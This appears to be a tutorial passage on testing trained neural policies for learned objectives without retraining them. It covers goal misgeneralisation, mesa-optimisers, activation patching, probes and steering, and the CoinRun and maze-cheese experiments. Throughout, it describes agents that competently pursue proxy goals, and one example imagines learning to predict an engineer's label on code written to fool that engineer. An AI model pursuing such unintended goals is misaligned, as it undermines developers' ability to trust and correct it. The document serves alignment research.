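# Testing trained neural policies for learned objectives without retraining them

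## What a learned objective is and how a trained policy can be tested for one

A neural policy is a network that takes an observation or text as input and outputs an action or a probability for each available action. Game-playing agents, robot controllers and language models are all neural policies. To produce an output, the network computes a long series of intermediate numbers, called activations. Training sets the weights, the numbers that determine how each activation is calculated from earlier ones. In reinforcement learning, the policy acts, a reward function scores the outcome, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring actions more likely. Training on examples is similar, but instead of a reward it uses a loss function, which measures how far the output is from the example.

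Once training ends, a policy's weights stay fixed. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, stress that the finished policy's output no longer depends on the objective used to train it. What the policy pursues, its learned objective, depends on what the weights compute and can differ from what the reward measured. Researchers can look for the learned objective by making frozen-weight interventions, which change the network's input or activations but not its weights, and recording what the policy does.

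### Why the reward does not settle the objective

In an example from Hubinger and colleagues, an agent learns to find its way through mazes and earns a reward for reaching a door. Every door in the training mazes is red, so the goals "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward throughout training. In a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, the first goal would lead the agent to a blue door and the second to a red object.

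Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, explain that two settings of a network's weights can both score well on the training data and still behave differently elsewhere. Which one training produces depends on chance, such as the random starting weights, and on the network's inductive biases, meaning the kinds of solution it finds most easily. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, expect training to produce a proxy when the proxy uses simpler features than the intended goal or yields reward more often. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives an example outside mazes, in which an agent learns to judge whether computer code is correct from labels that are always right. The agent may learn to predict either the correct label or the label a human engineer would give, and the two differ only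 on code written to fool the engineer.

A policy can learn a proxy even when the training data contain enough information to rule it out. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to collect apples in a grid world where monsters attack and shields give protection. Training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were almost always present. The agent never earned a reward for picking up a shield. In 200-step test episodes, it often destroyed all the monsters, then kept collecting shields and so gathered fewer apples. Agents trained on 100-step episodes, which were long enough to include stretches without monsters, did not do this.

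This kind of failure is called goal misgeneralisation, the competent pursuit of an unintended goal in situations unlike those of training. In another experiment by Shah and colleagues, an agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, which it could learn by following an expert bot. When the researchers flipped its view upside down, it got stuck near the edge of the map. This was a failure of capability, so it doesn't show what goal the agent had learned. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed the bot skilfully around the obstacles and accumulated negative reward. Only the second case meets their definition, which requires that the policy be capable of the intended goal in the new setting and that its behaviour fit some other goal. They make no claim about what goes on inside the network.

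### Four senses of "objective"

People use "a policy's objective" in different senses, which the maze with the red doors illustrates. The *training objective* is the reward or loss that the developers chose, here reaching a door. The *behavioural objective* is the goal that best describes what the policy does. Hubinger and colleagues define it more precisely as the objective that perfect inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from behaviour, would recover. If the agent walks up to red keys and ignores blue doors, its behavioural objective is to reach red things. Any object has a behavioural objective in this sense, even if it is as uninformative as a bottle cap's objective of behaving like a bottle cap.

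An *internally represented goal* is a state inside the network that represents a target and that the choice of action depends on. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) set a stricter condition for planning towards such goals, which is that the policy must consistently select behaviour by predicting whether it leads to some favoured set of outcomes.

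Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimiser if it internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score high on an objective function explicitly represented within it. The training algorithm is an optimiser because it searches through possible settings of the weights. If the network it finds is also an optimiser, that network is a *mesa-optimiser*, and the criterion by which it picks among its options is its *mesa-objective*. Whether a network qualifies depends on its internal structure rather than its behaviour. A bottle cap, for example, reliably keeps water in because someone optimised it for that, but it isn't an optimiser because it runs no search. The term "mesa-optimiser" describes the algorithm that the whole network runs, not a smaller agent inside it.

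Suppose three agents have finished the red-door training, and each walks to a red key in an open room with a blue door.

| How the agent works | Training objective | Behavioural objective | Internally represented goal | Mesa-objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turns towards whichever side of its view has more red | Reach a door | Reach red things | None | None |
| Stores the position of the nearest red object and steps towards it by a fixed rule | Reach a door | Reach red things | That position | None |
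| Runs through possible routes, predicts where each ends, scores the end points by redness and takes the best | Reach a door | Reach red things | Redness of a route's end point | Redness of a route's end point |

"Learned objective" is the general term and doesn't specify which of these descriptions is right. Some systems have a built-in search, which makes the criterion easy to find. Ngo and colleagues describe one such agent, PlaNet, which generates many action sequences, predicts the result of each with one learned model and scores it with another. In a single network without such parts, the criterion would have to be represented somewhere in the activations, so the tests for a mesa-optimiser are more demanding than those for a behavioural objective.

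*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because behavioural measures depend on how one has formalised goals and agents beforehand, and internal measures depend on how one interprets the internal states. This objection applies most strongly to the claim that a policy simply has a goal. It applies less to a comparison between two stated hypotheses, because each makes a prediction that can fail, although the experimenter still chooses which hypotheses to compare.

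### The general form of the experiment

A frozen-weight experiment on goals has four steps.

1. State at least two hypotheses about the goal, each of which fits the policy's behaviour in training.
2. Find a change to the input or the activations on which they predict different behaviour. In the platform game CoinRun, for instance, moving the coin away from the end of the level separates "get the coin" from "go right".
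3. Make the change with the weights as training left them, and record what the policy does.
4. Compare the result with the run without the change, and with a control change that should make little difference if the favoured hypothesis is right.

With $M$ for the outcome of interest, such as the share of episodes in which the agent reaches the red object, the effect of the intervention is

$$\Delta = M(\text{with the intervention}) - M(\text{without it}).$$

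The sign of the score is a convention. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of methods for studying networks' internals, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) subtract in the opposite order, so removing a part that a behaviour depends on gives a positive score. For changes to activations, they also recommend repeating the intervention on randomly chosen components of the same size as a control, because a large effect means little if disturbing any part of the network would have produced it.

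The simplest experiments change only the input, and a recent one shows how much these can reveal. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach an object of a given colour and shape in a maze, some of them on one such object and others on two in succession. The training mazes held a single object, so training never required a choice. The researchers then put each agent in mazes with two objects, covering all 276 pairs of 24 objects, for 100 episodes per pair, and recorded which object the agent reached first. To find out whether the choices hung together, they gave each object $A$ a score $s_A$ and modelled the probability that an agent prefers $A$ to $B$ as

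$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \sigma(s_A - s_B),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If an agent's choices ran in circles, no set of scores could describe them. In fact, scores fitted to three quarters of the data correctly predicted the more frequent choice in 89.73% of the held-out pairs. The agents had something close to a consistent ranking over objects, though nothing in training had asked for one.

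It would have been hard to guess that shape tended to carry over to new objects more strongly than colour in these mazes. Langosco and colleagues ran a similar test on an agent trained to reach a yellow diagonal line, and found the opposite preference. Given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, the agent went for the yellow gem 89% of the time. Both experiments used maze agents that worked from images. Results like these establish a behavioural objective, but determining which row of the table above an agent belongs in requires interventions on activations.

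### Four kinds of intervention

Write $f(x)$ for the policy's output on input $x$, and $h(x)$ for the activations at some chosen place in the network. An **input change** replaces $x$ with another input $x'$ and leaves the network to run as usual:

$$\Delta_{\text{input}} = M(f(x')) - M(f(x)).$$

**Activation patching** keeps the input $x$ but overwrites some of the activations with those from a run on $x'$:

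$$\Delta_{\text{patch}} = M\big(f(x \mid h \leftarrow h(x'))\big) - M(f(x)).$$

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) calls the run on $x'$ the source and the run on $x$ the destination. The rest of the network computes from the altered values.

**Ablation** removes a component's contribution, most simply by setting its activations to zero:

$$h \leftarrow 0.$$

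However, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value, and many researchers use the component's average activation instead.

**Steering** adds a fixed set of numbers $v$, the steering vector, with a strength $m$:

$$h \leftarrow h + m v.$$

A network with two hidden units and one output is small enough to work through by hand. Imagine a corridor version of the red-door task, in which the agent steps left or right. Unit $D$ is $-1$ if the door is on the left and $+1$ if it is on the right. Unit $R$ does the same for the red object. The output is

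$$y = 0.2D + 1.0R,$$

and the agent steps right if $y$ is positive and left if it is negative. In training the door is the red object, so $D = R$ and the agent goes the right way every time. It would do so with any two weights whose sum is positive. Swap them, so that the door gets 1.0 and the red object 0.2, and every output in training stays exactly the same.

Does this agent follow the door or the colour? Take as the destination a corridor with a red door on the left. Here $D = R = -1$, so $y = -1.2$ and the agent steps left. Take as the source a corridor with a red door on the right, where $D = R = +1$. Now run the destination again, but overwrite $R$ with the value saved from the source. The output becomes $0.2 \times (-1) + 1.0 \times (+1) = +0.8$, and the agent steps right, away from the door. The effect is $0.8 - (-1.2) = 2.0$. The control is to patch $D$ instead, and the other interventions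 follow in the same way:

| Run on the corridor with the red door on the left | $D$ | $R$ | $y$ | Step | Effect on $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | −1 | −1 | −1.2 | left | – |
| Patch $R$ from the source | −1 | +1 | +0.8 | right | +2.0 |
| Patch $D$ from the source | +1 | −1 | −0.8 | left | +0.4 |
| Ablate $R$ (set to zero) | −1 | 0 | −0.2 | left | +1.0 |
| Steer $R$ by +1.5 | −1 | +0.5 | +0.3 | right | +1.5 |

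The agent follows the colour. Both corridors were ordinary training inputs in which door and colour agreed, and the two disagreed only inside the patched run. Patching, unlike changing the input, can create this disagreement using only ordinary training inputs. In the ablation row, the agent still steps left without $R$, so an experimenter who recorded only the direction of the step would wrongly conclude that $R$ did not matter. The network has an internal state that represents a target, but it applies a fixed rule to that state, so redirecting an agent by patching is not evidence of search.

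In real networks, what a patch finds depends heavily on the choice of the two inputs, because patching can locate only what differs between them. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with a language model that completes "The Colosseum is in". Patching from "The Louvre is in" finds the activations that deal with the landmark, while patching from the Italian version of the sentence finds those that deal with the language. The direction of the patch matters too. If a behaviour needs components A and B together, copying A from a run that shows the behaviour into a run that lacks it restores nothing, because B is still wrong, but copying a wrong A into a good run breaks the behaviour. If either component is enough alone, the first patch restores the behaviour and the second leaves it intact. Patching into a run that lacks the behaviour therefore tests whether a component is sufficient to restore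 it, while patching into a run that shows the behaviour tests whether the component is necessary, and neither result implies the other.

### Why a probe alone shows only correlation

A probe is a small separate model that researchers train to read some property off a network's activations. The usual linear kind, in the notation of Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, predicts the property as

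$$\hat{f} = W^\top a + b,$$

where $a$ is the activations and $W$ and $b$ are the numbers that the probe learns. It is tempting to conclude that if a probe can read the position of the cheese or the king out of a policy, then the policy is using it. The corridor agent shows why this does not follow. On training corridors a probe on unit $D$ reads off the side of the red object with perfect accuracy, and so does a probe on unit $R$. Yet patching $R$ moves the output five times as far as patching $D$.

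Trained networks also show this gap between what a probe can decode and what affects the output. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a vision network to count objects in an image. In the final layers, a probe on the image patches containing objects decoded the total count with over 90% accuracy, but swapping those activations between images didn't change the network's answer. In the middle layers, the probe did poorly on the same patches, but swapping their activations changed the answer from one to two or from two to one.

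Emneby and colleagues found that the best-fitting probe can be the least effective for intervening on a model. They fitted probes for the birth year of named people in the language model Llama-2-7B. They then copied the activation along each probe's direction from a run on one person into a run on another, and measured how far the model's predicted decade remained from the first person's decade of birth. A probe fitted by ordinary least squares had the lowest reading error, but intervening along its direction left an error of 13.7, the same as with no intervention. A probe with a penalty on large weights read the birth year less accurately but cut the error to 7.1. They measured reading error on the same data that they used for fitting, which favours the unpenalised probe. However, the pattern also held in a toy network for which they had every possible input up to a fixed length, so sampling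 noise cannot be the whole explanation. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports a similar result from ablation. Removing features that both a probe and the model's output relied on flipped the output far more often than removing features that only the probe relied on.

The practical advice in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) is to use probes to generate hypotheses, and to confirm them by intervening. The probe can supply the intervention. In amnesic probing, which Barez and colleagues describe, researchers take the direction $w$ along which a probe reads the property and subtract that part of the activations,

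$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h^\top w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w,$$

then see whether behaviour changes. If it does, the removed information probably mattered, provided that the removal did not damage something else. If it does not, the question stays open, since the network may hold a second copy.

### What counts as leaving the weights alone

Fitting a probe trains only the probe and leaves the policy's weights and behaviour unchanged. Fine-tuning changes the policy's weights, so an objective found afterwards may have come from the fine-tuning.

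Editing weights by hand is a border case, and the border is thinner than it looks. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, write one layer of a steered network as

$$h_{i+1} = W h_i + b + m v,$$

where $W$ and the bias $b$ are weights of the policy. Adding $mv$ to the activations is arithmetically the same as changing the bias to $b + mv$. What keeps steering on the frozen side is the way researchers use it. They can switch the vector on for one run and off for the next, so the untouched policy serves as its own comparison.

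How strong the evidence from steering is also depends on how the vector was obtained. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) distinguishes between methods that compute a vector directly from the network's activations and methods that search for one by optimisation. Searching for a vector makes steering more like fine-tuning. A vector optimised to produce a behaviour shows that the network can produce it, but is weaker evidence that the policy was already pursuing anything of the kind.

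## CoinRun, where moving the coin separates two goals

CoinRun is a platform game in which the player starts at the left of a level and dodges enemies and traps to reach a coin. The game generates each level afresh, so an agent can't succeed by memorising a few routes. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 levels that all had the coin at the far right, next to a wall. The only reward was 10 points for picking up the coin, which also ended the episode. They then ran the agent, with its weights unchanged, on levels that had the coin at a random reachable spot.

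As in the maze with the red doors, success in training could not show whether the agent had learned to get the coin or to reach the end of the level, and more levels of the same kind would not have helped. When the coin was moved, the agent still avoided hazards competently, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

The number of coins the agent collects is a misleading measure of its goal, because the coin often lies on the way to the end of the level. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment and found that the agent still picked up the moved coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels. A crude program that chose at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down and right got the coin 55.50% of the time. The trained agent's small lead could come entirely from dying less often. Individual episodes are better evidence. In one,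 the agent jumps repeatedly against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it. The paper also compares this agent with an algorithm from the company Armstrong works for. Its scoring differs from that of Langosco and colleagues, so the two sets of rates are not comparable.

Langosco and colleagues used a different baseline, the rate at which an agent that could not see the coin would hit it by accident. Their agent missed the coin somewhat less often than a blind agent would, so the coin may have attracted it slightly, even though the agent had seen coins only at the end of levels during training.

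### Keys and chests

In a second game, the agent moves through a maze of keys and chests. When it reaches a chest while carrying a key, it opens the chest, uses up the key, and earns a reward. Langosco and colleagues trained the agent in mazes with twice as many chests as keys and tested it in mazes with twice as many keys as chests.

In a training maze with, say, four keys and eight chests, the agent can open only four chests, so every key is worth one reward, and chests are easy to find. In a test maze with eight keys and four chests, half of the keys are useless. The agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, and the delay lowered its time-discounted reward. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys in its own inventory, which the game displays in a corner of the screen.

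Langosco and colleagues describe the learned goal as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. Unlike reaching the end in CoinRun, collecting keys was never a perfect proxy for the reward, since an agent that never visited a chest would have earned nothing. The behaviour also identifies the goal less precisely than it did in CoinRun. A rule such as "take every key in sight, then open the chests" would explain most of it too, including the inventory episodes, because an agent that treated the displayed keys as uncollected would never get to the chests.

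### How far one step shifts the odds

A small calculation shows what moving the coin achieves. Take three candidate goals: get the coin, reach the end wall, and keep moving right. At each moment the agent either goes on to the right or stops and turns back. Under goal $g$, let the option that serves the goal have value $U_g = 1$ and the other option $U_g = 0$. Since real agents make mistakes, assume that the agent chooses by a softmax rule, which makes better options more likely without making them certain:

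$$P(a \mid g) = \frac{e^{\beta U_g(a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta U_g(a')}}.$$

The number $\beta$ expresses how reliably the agent picks the better option. With $\beta = 2$, it does so with probability $e^2/(e^2+1) = 0.88$. The probability of going on to the right is then:

| Situation | Get the coin | Reach the end wall | Keep moving right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training level, coin ahead by the wall | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
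| Test level, coin just behind the agent | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| At an end wall the agent can walk through, coin behind it | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.88 |

An observer starts with a probability of one third for each goal. Any number of steps to the right in training levels leaves these probabilities unchanged, because such steps are equally likely under all three goals. A single step to the right with the coin behind the agent multiplies the odds of "wall" against "coin" by $0.88/0.12 \approx 7.4$. The probability of "coin" drops to 0.06, and after three such steps to about 0.001. A step back towards the coin would divide the odds by the same factor. If the coin lies directly on the agent's path, picking it up doesn't change the odds, so the 59% of coins collected is weak evidence.

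These figures depend on $\beta$. Each step would shift the odds by a factor of only 1.6 for a clumsier agent with $\beta = 0.5$, and by a factor of 148 for a nearly faultless one with $\beta = 5$. An observer who is wrong about the agent's competence will therefore misjudge the strength of the evidence.

Moving the coin leaves "reach the end wall" and "keep moving right" equally probable, at almost one half each. To separate them, Langosco and colleagues replaced the solid wall at the end with one that the agent could pass through. The agent reached this wall 114 times and continued through it every time. In the example, a single step through the wall raises the probability of "keep moving right" to 0.88.

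The same experiment showed a mismatch between two outputs of the network, an actor that chooses the actions and a critic that predicts future reward and guides the actor's training. On 950 images from different stages of the levels, the critic's prediction was much higher near the end, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. The prediction was highest when the agent was just short of the wall, so the agent would have stopped there if the actor had followed the critic. An observer who inferred the goal from the critic's output would have concluded that it was the wall, which did not match what the agent did.

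Langosco and colleagues mention another possible explanation, which is that an agent trained to pursue a coin in a fixed place might not recognise the coin elsewhere. An agent whose coin detector works only beside a wall would also run past the moved coin. The moved-coin test can't distinguish this failure of perception from indifference to coins.

Langosco and colleagues also propose a general form of this calculation, which first asks whether the behaviour looks goal-directed at all. It compares the probability of a path $\tau$ under a range of goals,

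$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_R p_{\text{agt}}(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R),$$

where $\eta(R)$ is the prior probability of goal $R$, with its probability under a range of "devices", fixed rules that turn each observation into an action. Goal misgeneralisation requires low reward and a higher probability under the goals. They tried this on scripted paths in a 20-by-20 grid. Paths that headed for the goal's old location after it had moved came out as goal-directed with probability 0.9999. Paths that moved at random until they struck a memorised route scored 0.07. They acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments.

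### What behaviour alone can identify

Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from behaviour, has no unique solution. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell showed in 2000 that in a single environment an observed policy $\pi$ is optimal for exactly those reward functions $R$ that satisfy

$$(P_\pi - P_a)(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R \ge 0 \quad \text{for every action } a.$$

$P_\pi$ and $P_a$ contain the probabilities of moving between states under the policy and under action $a$, $I$ is the identity matrix, and $\gamma$ is the agent's discount factor. The condition holds when deviating from the policy for one step never increases the agent's expected return. Infinitely many reward functions usually meet it, always including $R = 0$, which makes every action equally good.

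Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, divide the ambiguity about an agent's reward function into two kinds. The first is representational. Doubling every reward or adding 5 to each never changes the best course of action, so no experiment can detect the difference. The second is experimental: two reward functions would lead to different behaviour in some environment, but not in the one the observer used. In their example, an agent always takes the shortest path to square $x$ of a maze. Perhaps only $x$ is rewarding, or perhaps square $y$ on the way also carries a smaller reward. Observing the agent after rearranging the walls shows which is true, and further mazes show how much shorter the trip to $y$ must be before the agent prefers it.

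Amin and Singh prove that an experimenter who can choose the environments freely can remove all experimental ambiguity. The agent first chooses between pairs of states. One environment can contain many such choices, so a knockout tournament among $d$ states finds the most rewarding one in about $\log_2 d$ experiments, and a similar tournament finds the least rewarding. For each remaining state, the agent then chooses between staying there and a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability $\alpha$ and to the best with probability $1 - \alpha$. The experimenter adjusts $\alpha$ until the two options are equally attractive. The state's reward is then $1 - \alpha$, on a scale where the worst state scores 0 and the best 1. The experimenter can run the searches for all states in parallel, so reaching a precision of $\varepsilon$ takes on the order of $\log(d/\varepsilon)$ experiments.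 For 100 states and a precision of 0.01, about 21 experiments are enough.

Few experimenters have such freedom. For experimenters who can choose only from a limited set of environments, Amin and Singh suggest picking, each time, the one guaranteed to eliminate the most remaining reward functions. They prove that this strategy is close to optimal. They also simulated agents in 10-by-10 mazes with one square worth 10 and five worth 1 each. With only one maze to observe, the most accurate method they tried misjudged at least one square's reward by more than 5.

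Moving the coin and opening the wall follow the same logic, but the theorem assumes that the agent behaves optimally in every new environment. Armstrong and colleagues show a CoinRun level in which the standard agent stays stuck on the left because of monsters ahead. An observer who assumed optimal play would have to conclude that the agent gained at least as much by standing still as by reaching the end. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) list the theorem's other conditions, including full observability and perfect generalisation to new environments. They consider these conditions unlikely to hold for agents built on language models.

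In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) prove limits on how well an observer can predict an agent's behaviour in a new environment without running it there, even if the observer knows what the agent is maximising. They assume that the agent chooses using a model of the world that correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in the training environment. The observer remains uncertain about what that model predicts in other environments.

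In their example, a medical AI chooses between treatments 0 and 1. The outcome $Y$ is 1 if the patient is healthy and 0 otherwise, and 40% of patients have a blood-pressure reading of $Z = 1$. The AI will now treat patients who take a second drug that sets $Z$ to 1 for everyone. The training data show how patients who already had $Z = 1$ respond. For everyone else, the AI's model could predict anything. In the worst case for treatment $d$ compared with treatment $d^*$, it predicts that all the others stay ill under $d$ and get well under $d^*$. The smallest possible advantage of $d$ is therefore

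$$\Delta_{\min} = P_d(Z{=}1, Y{=}1) + P_{d^*}(Z{=}1, Y{=}0) - 1.$$

The observer can rule out $d^*$ only if this number is positive. For treatment 1 over treatment 0 it is $0.4 + 0.2 - 1 = -0.4$, and for treatment 0 over treatment 1 it is $0.2 + 0 - 1 = -0.8$, so both choices remain possible. Bellot and colleagues give two world models that agree on all the training data. In one, treatment 1 would leave 80% of the new patients healthy and treatment 0 only 20%, while in the other the figures are 40% and 80% respectively.

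The bound can become positive only if the new condition was already common in training. As its frequency falls towards zero, the bound falls to −1, its lowest possible value. By this reasoning, an agent's behaviour on levels that always had the coin at the end lets us rule out almost nothing about its behaviour on levels that have the coin elsewhere. Competence in several environments tightens the bounds. If the agent learns only that something has changed, and not how, we cannot rule out any decision.

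If the agent has learned a proxy with no known relation to the measured outcome, the observer can infer nothing about the agent's choices in the new environment. If at least 90% of patients who are healthy by the measured outcome are also healthy by the proxy, the bounds become −0.64 and −0.82, a little looser than before.

Running the fixed policy in the new environment avoids these limits for that environment, but they still apply to predictions about a third. The two medical models also show that agents with the same goal can choose differently because their beliefs differ, so a surprising choice may come from an agent's beliefs rather than from an unexpected goal.

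### A score for goal-directedness

The softmax example compared goals with one another. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, ask how well any given goal predicts what a policy does, compared with the assumption that it acts at random. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness or MEG, uses the same softmax idea but fits $\beta$ to the policy instead of assuming a value. For a policy $\pi$ and a utility function $U$,

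$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\beta}\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t \left(\log \pi_\beta(a_t \mid s_t) - \log \frac{1}{|A|}\right)\right].$$

This form applies when the agent sees the full state $s_t$ and chooses among $|A|$ actions at each step. $\pi_\beta$ is the policy that pursues $U$ with reliability $\beta$ and is otherwise as random as possible. A score of 0 means the goal predicts the actions no better than chance.

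If a mouse can go left or right, with cheese on one side, and goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best-fitting $\pi_\beta$ does too. The average log-probability that $\pi_\beta$ assigns to the mouse's actions is $0.8\ln 0.8 + 0.2 \ln 0.2 = -0.50$, while guessing at random gives $\ln 0.5 = -0.69$. The score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would get the maximum, 0.69.

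Computing the score does not change the policy. The algorithm starts with some $\beta$, computes the corresponding $\pi_\beta$, and compares the utility it achieves with that of the tested policy. If the tested policy achieves more, the algorithm raises $\beta$, and otherwise lowers it, until the two utilities match. The algorithm needs to run different policies in the environment, so recordings of the agent's behaviour are not enough.

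MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure in a small grid world with a cliff. The score fell towards zero as they made a good policy more random. It also fell when they enlarged the target area, because reaching an easy target is weaker evidence that a policy is aiming for it.

MEG scores on CoinRun would depend heavily on the choice of test levels. If an agent steps right 90% of the time at junctions where the coin is equally often on the left and on the right, the goal "go right" scores 0.37 and "go to the coin" correctly scores 0. If the coin were always on the left, "go to the coin" would also score 0.37, because MEG gives the same score to a policy that reliably avoids a target as to one that reliably seeks it. The observer therefore also has to check the sign of $\beta$.

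The choice of variables also matters. If the set of utility functions is flexible enough, every deterministic policy is maximally goal-directed towards its own actions, so MacDermott and colleagues see little point in measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it outputs. A policy may also be pursuing something that nobody thought to measure. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that examining a network's internals could avoid some of these problems.

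### Making a CoinRun agent blind to chosen objects

Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding RL Vision*, had already examined the internals of a CoinRun agent that they trained on the original version of the game for about 2 billion steps. The agent had five convolutional layers, which scan an image for patterns. In the third, they found directions in the activations that corresponded to buzzsaws, coins and enemies moving left. They then estimated how much each one contributed to the critic's prediction of success, and found that coins usually contributed positively.

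These estimates are not enough to conclude that the agent pursued coins. Hilton and colleagues point out that coins and long walls both appear at the end of every training level. If the prediction should rise by 2 percentage points when the end comes into view, the network could add 1 for the coin and 1 for the wall, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall, with much the same result.

Hilton and colleagues checked that the agent used the directions they had found by editing the network's weights by hand, without retraining it. They multiplied the weights $K$ of the next convolutional layer by the matrix $P = I - v v^\top / \lVert v \rVert^2$, which removes the component of an activation along a direction $v$, as in amnesic probing. Since $(PK)^\top a = K^\top (Pa)$, this edit is equivalent to ablating that component of the activations $a$ entering the layer and keeping the original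 weights.

They ran each version on 10,000 levels and recorded what the agent had collided with when it failed:

| Version | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Buzzsaw direction removed | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Left-moving-enemy direction removed | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |
| Original, buzzsaws invisible on screen | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

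Removing the buzzsaw direction made collisions with buzzsaws about 34 times as common and left the other failure rates almost unchanged. Removing the direction for left-moving enemies also raised collisions with right-moving ones, perhaps because enemies can turn around. The edit only partly blinded the network to buzzsaws. An agent that could not see them at all (last row) failed far more often, so the edited network must have had other ways of detecting them. Repeating the edit achieved at most about 50% blindness before other abilities suffered.

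Both edits concerned hazards, so they show how the agent avoided danger but not what it was heading for. Removing the coin direction would have come closer to testing the agent's goal, but only on levels where the coin was not at the end. On ordinary levels, an agent that just kept moving right would have reached the coin anyway.

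## The maze policy whose target can be moved by editing activations

Hilton and colleagues' edits changed which hazards the CoinRun agent could avoid, but not where it was heading. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) describes edits to activations that changed a policy's destination. Langosco and colleagues had trained this policy to steer a mouse through mazes to a piece of cheese. The network has 15 convolutional layers and 3.5 million parameters. It receives a 64-by-64-pixel image of the whole maze and outputs probabilities for moving in each of four directions and for staying put.

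The mouse starts each maze at the bottom left. In training, the cheese was always in the 5-by-5 block of squares in the top-right corner, and reaching it earned 10 points and ended the episode. When the cheese can be placed anywhere, the mouse sometimes goes to the cheese, sometimes heads for the top-right corner, and in some mazes ends up at neither.

Going to the corner was an imperfect proxy, like collecting keys in the earlier game, because a mouse that stopped there would often have missed the cheese. Alex Turner, a co-author of the study, reports in a separate post that a related network, trained with the cheese always in the exact top-right square, never goes out of its way for cheese.

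### What decides between the cheese and the corner

The mazes have no loops, so there is exactly one shortest route between any two squares. In many mazes the routes to the cheese and to the corner begin together and part at what Mini and colleagues call the decision square. They sampled 10,000 mazes and discarded those without a decision square or with the cheese inside the training region. In the remaining 5,239 mazes the mouse reached the cheese 71.4% of the time, so an observer who always predicted "cheese" would be right that often. A logistic regression on three distances was right in 82.4% of held-out mazes, which removes more than a third of the errors:

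| Distances used to predict whether the mouse reaches the cheese | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (always predict "cheese") | 71.4% |
| All three | 82.4% |
| Without the straight-line distance from cheese to corner | 75.9% |
| Without the number of steps from decision square to cheese | 81.9% |
| Without the straight-line distance from decision square to cheese | 81.7% |

The mouse is less likely to reach the cheese when any of the three distances is larger. With $d_1$, $d_2$ and $d_3$ for the distances in the order of the last three rows, the fitted formula is

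$$P(\text{cheese}) = \sigma(1.355 - 1.405\,d_1 - 0.577\,d_2 - 0.516\,d_3).$$

The size of the first number suggests that the distances are measured in standard deviations from their averages. If so, the predicted probability in a maze with average distances is 0.79. Moving the cheese one standard deviation further from the corner, with the other two distances unchanged, lowers it to 0.49. Mini and colleagues warn against relying on the exact coefficients, because the distances are correlated. They put more weight on the coefficients' signs, which stayed the same in 2,000 random splits of the data.

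"Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network" concludes that the policy pursues different goals in different contexts. The effect of the number of steps to the cheese is weak evidence for this, because discounting makes a distant reward worth less, and a longer route gives a mouse that acts partly at random more chances to stray. The effect of the cheese's distance from the top right corner is also compatible with a single goal. A mouse that got a small reward for every step spent near that corner, and a one-time reward for the cheese, would detour more readily when the cheese was near the corner.

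The effect of the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese is harder to explain in this way. A mouse that only weighed rewards against travelling time would ignore how near the cheese was on the screen. This effect is also the least secure of the three. In comments on the team's first post, *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, the researchers report that this distance did not predict the outcome in some regressions on a second set of 10,000 mazes. In 13 networks trained with cheese regions of different sizes, its coefficient was negative in nine, zero in three and positive in one. The coefficients of the other two distances were negative in all 13.

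Other maze agents also show traces of more than one goal. Brown and Young found that agents trained on one object and then on another still favoured features of the first. Their method gave each object a single score, so it could not show whether the agents' preferences also varied with the maze's layout.

### Eleven channels that follow the cheese

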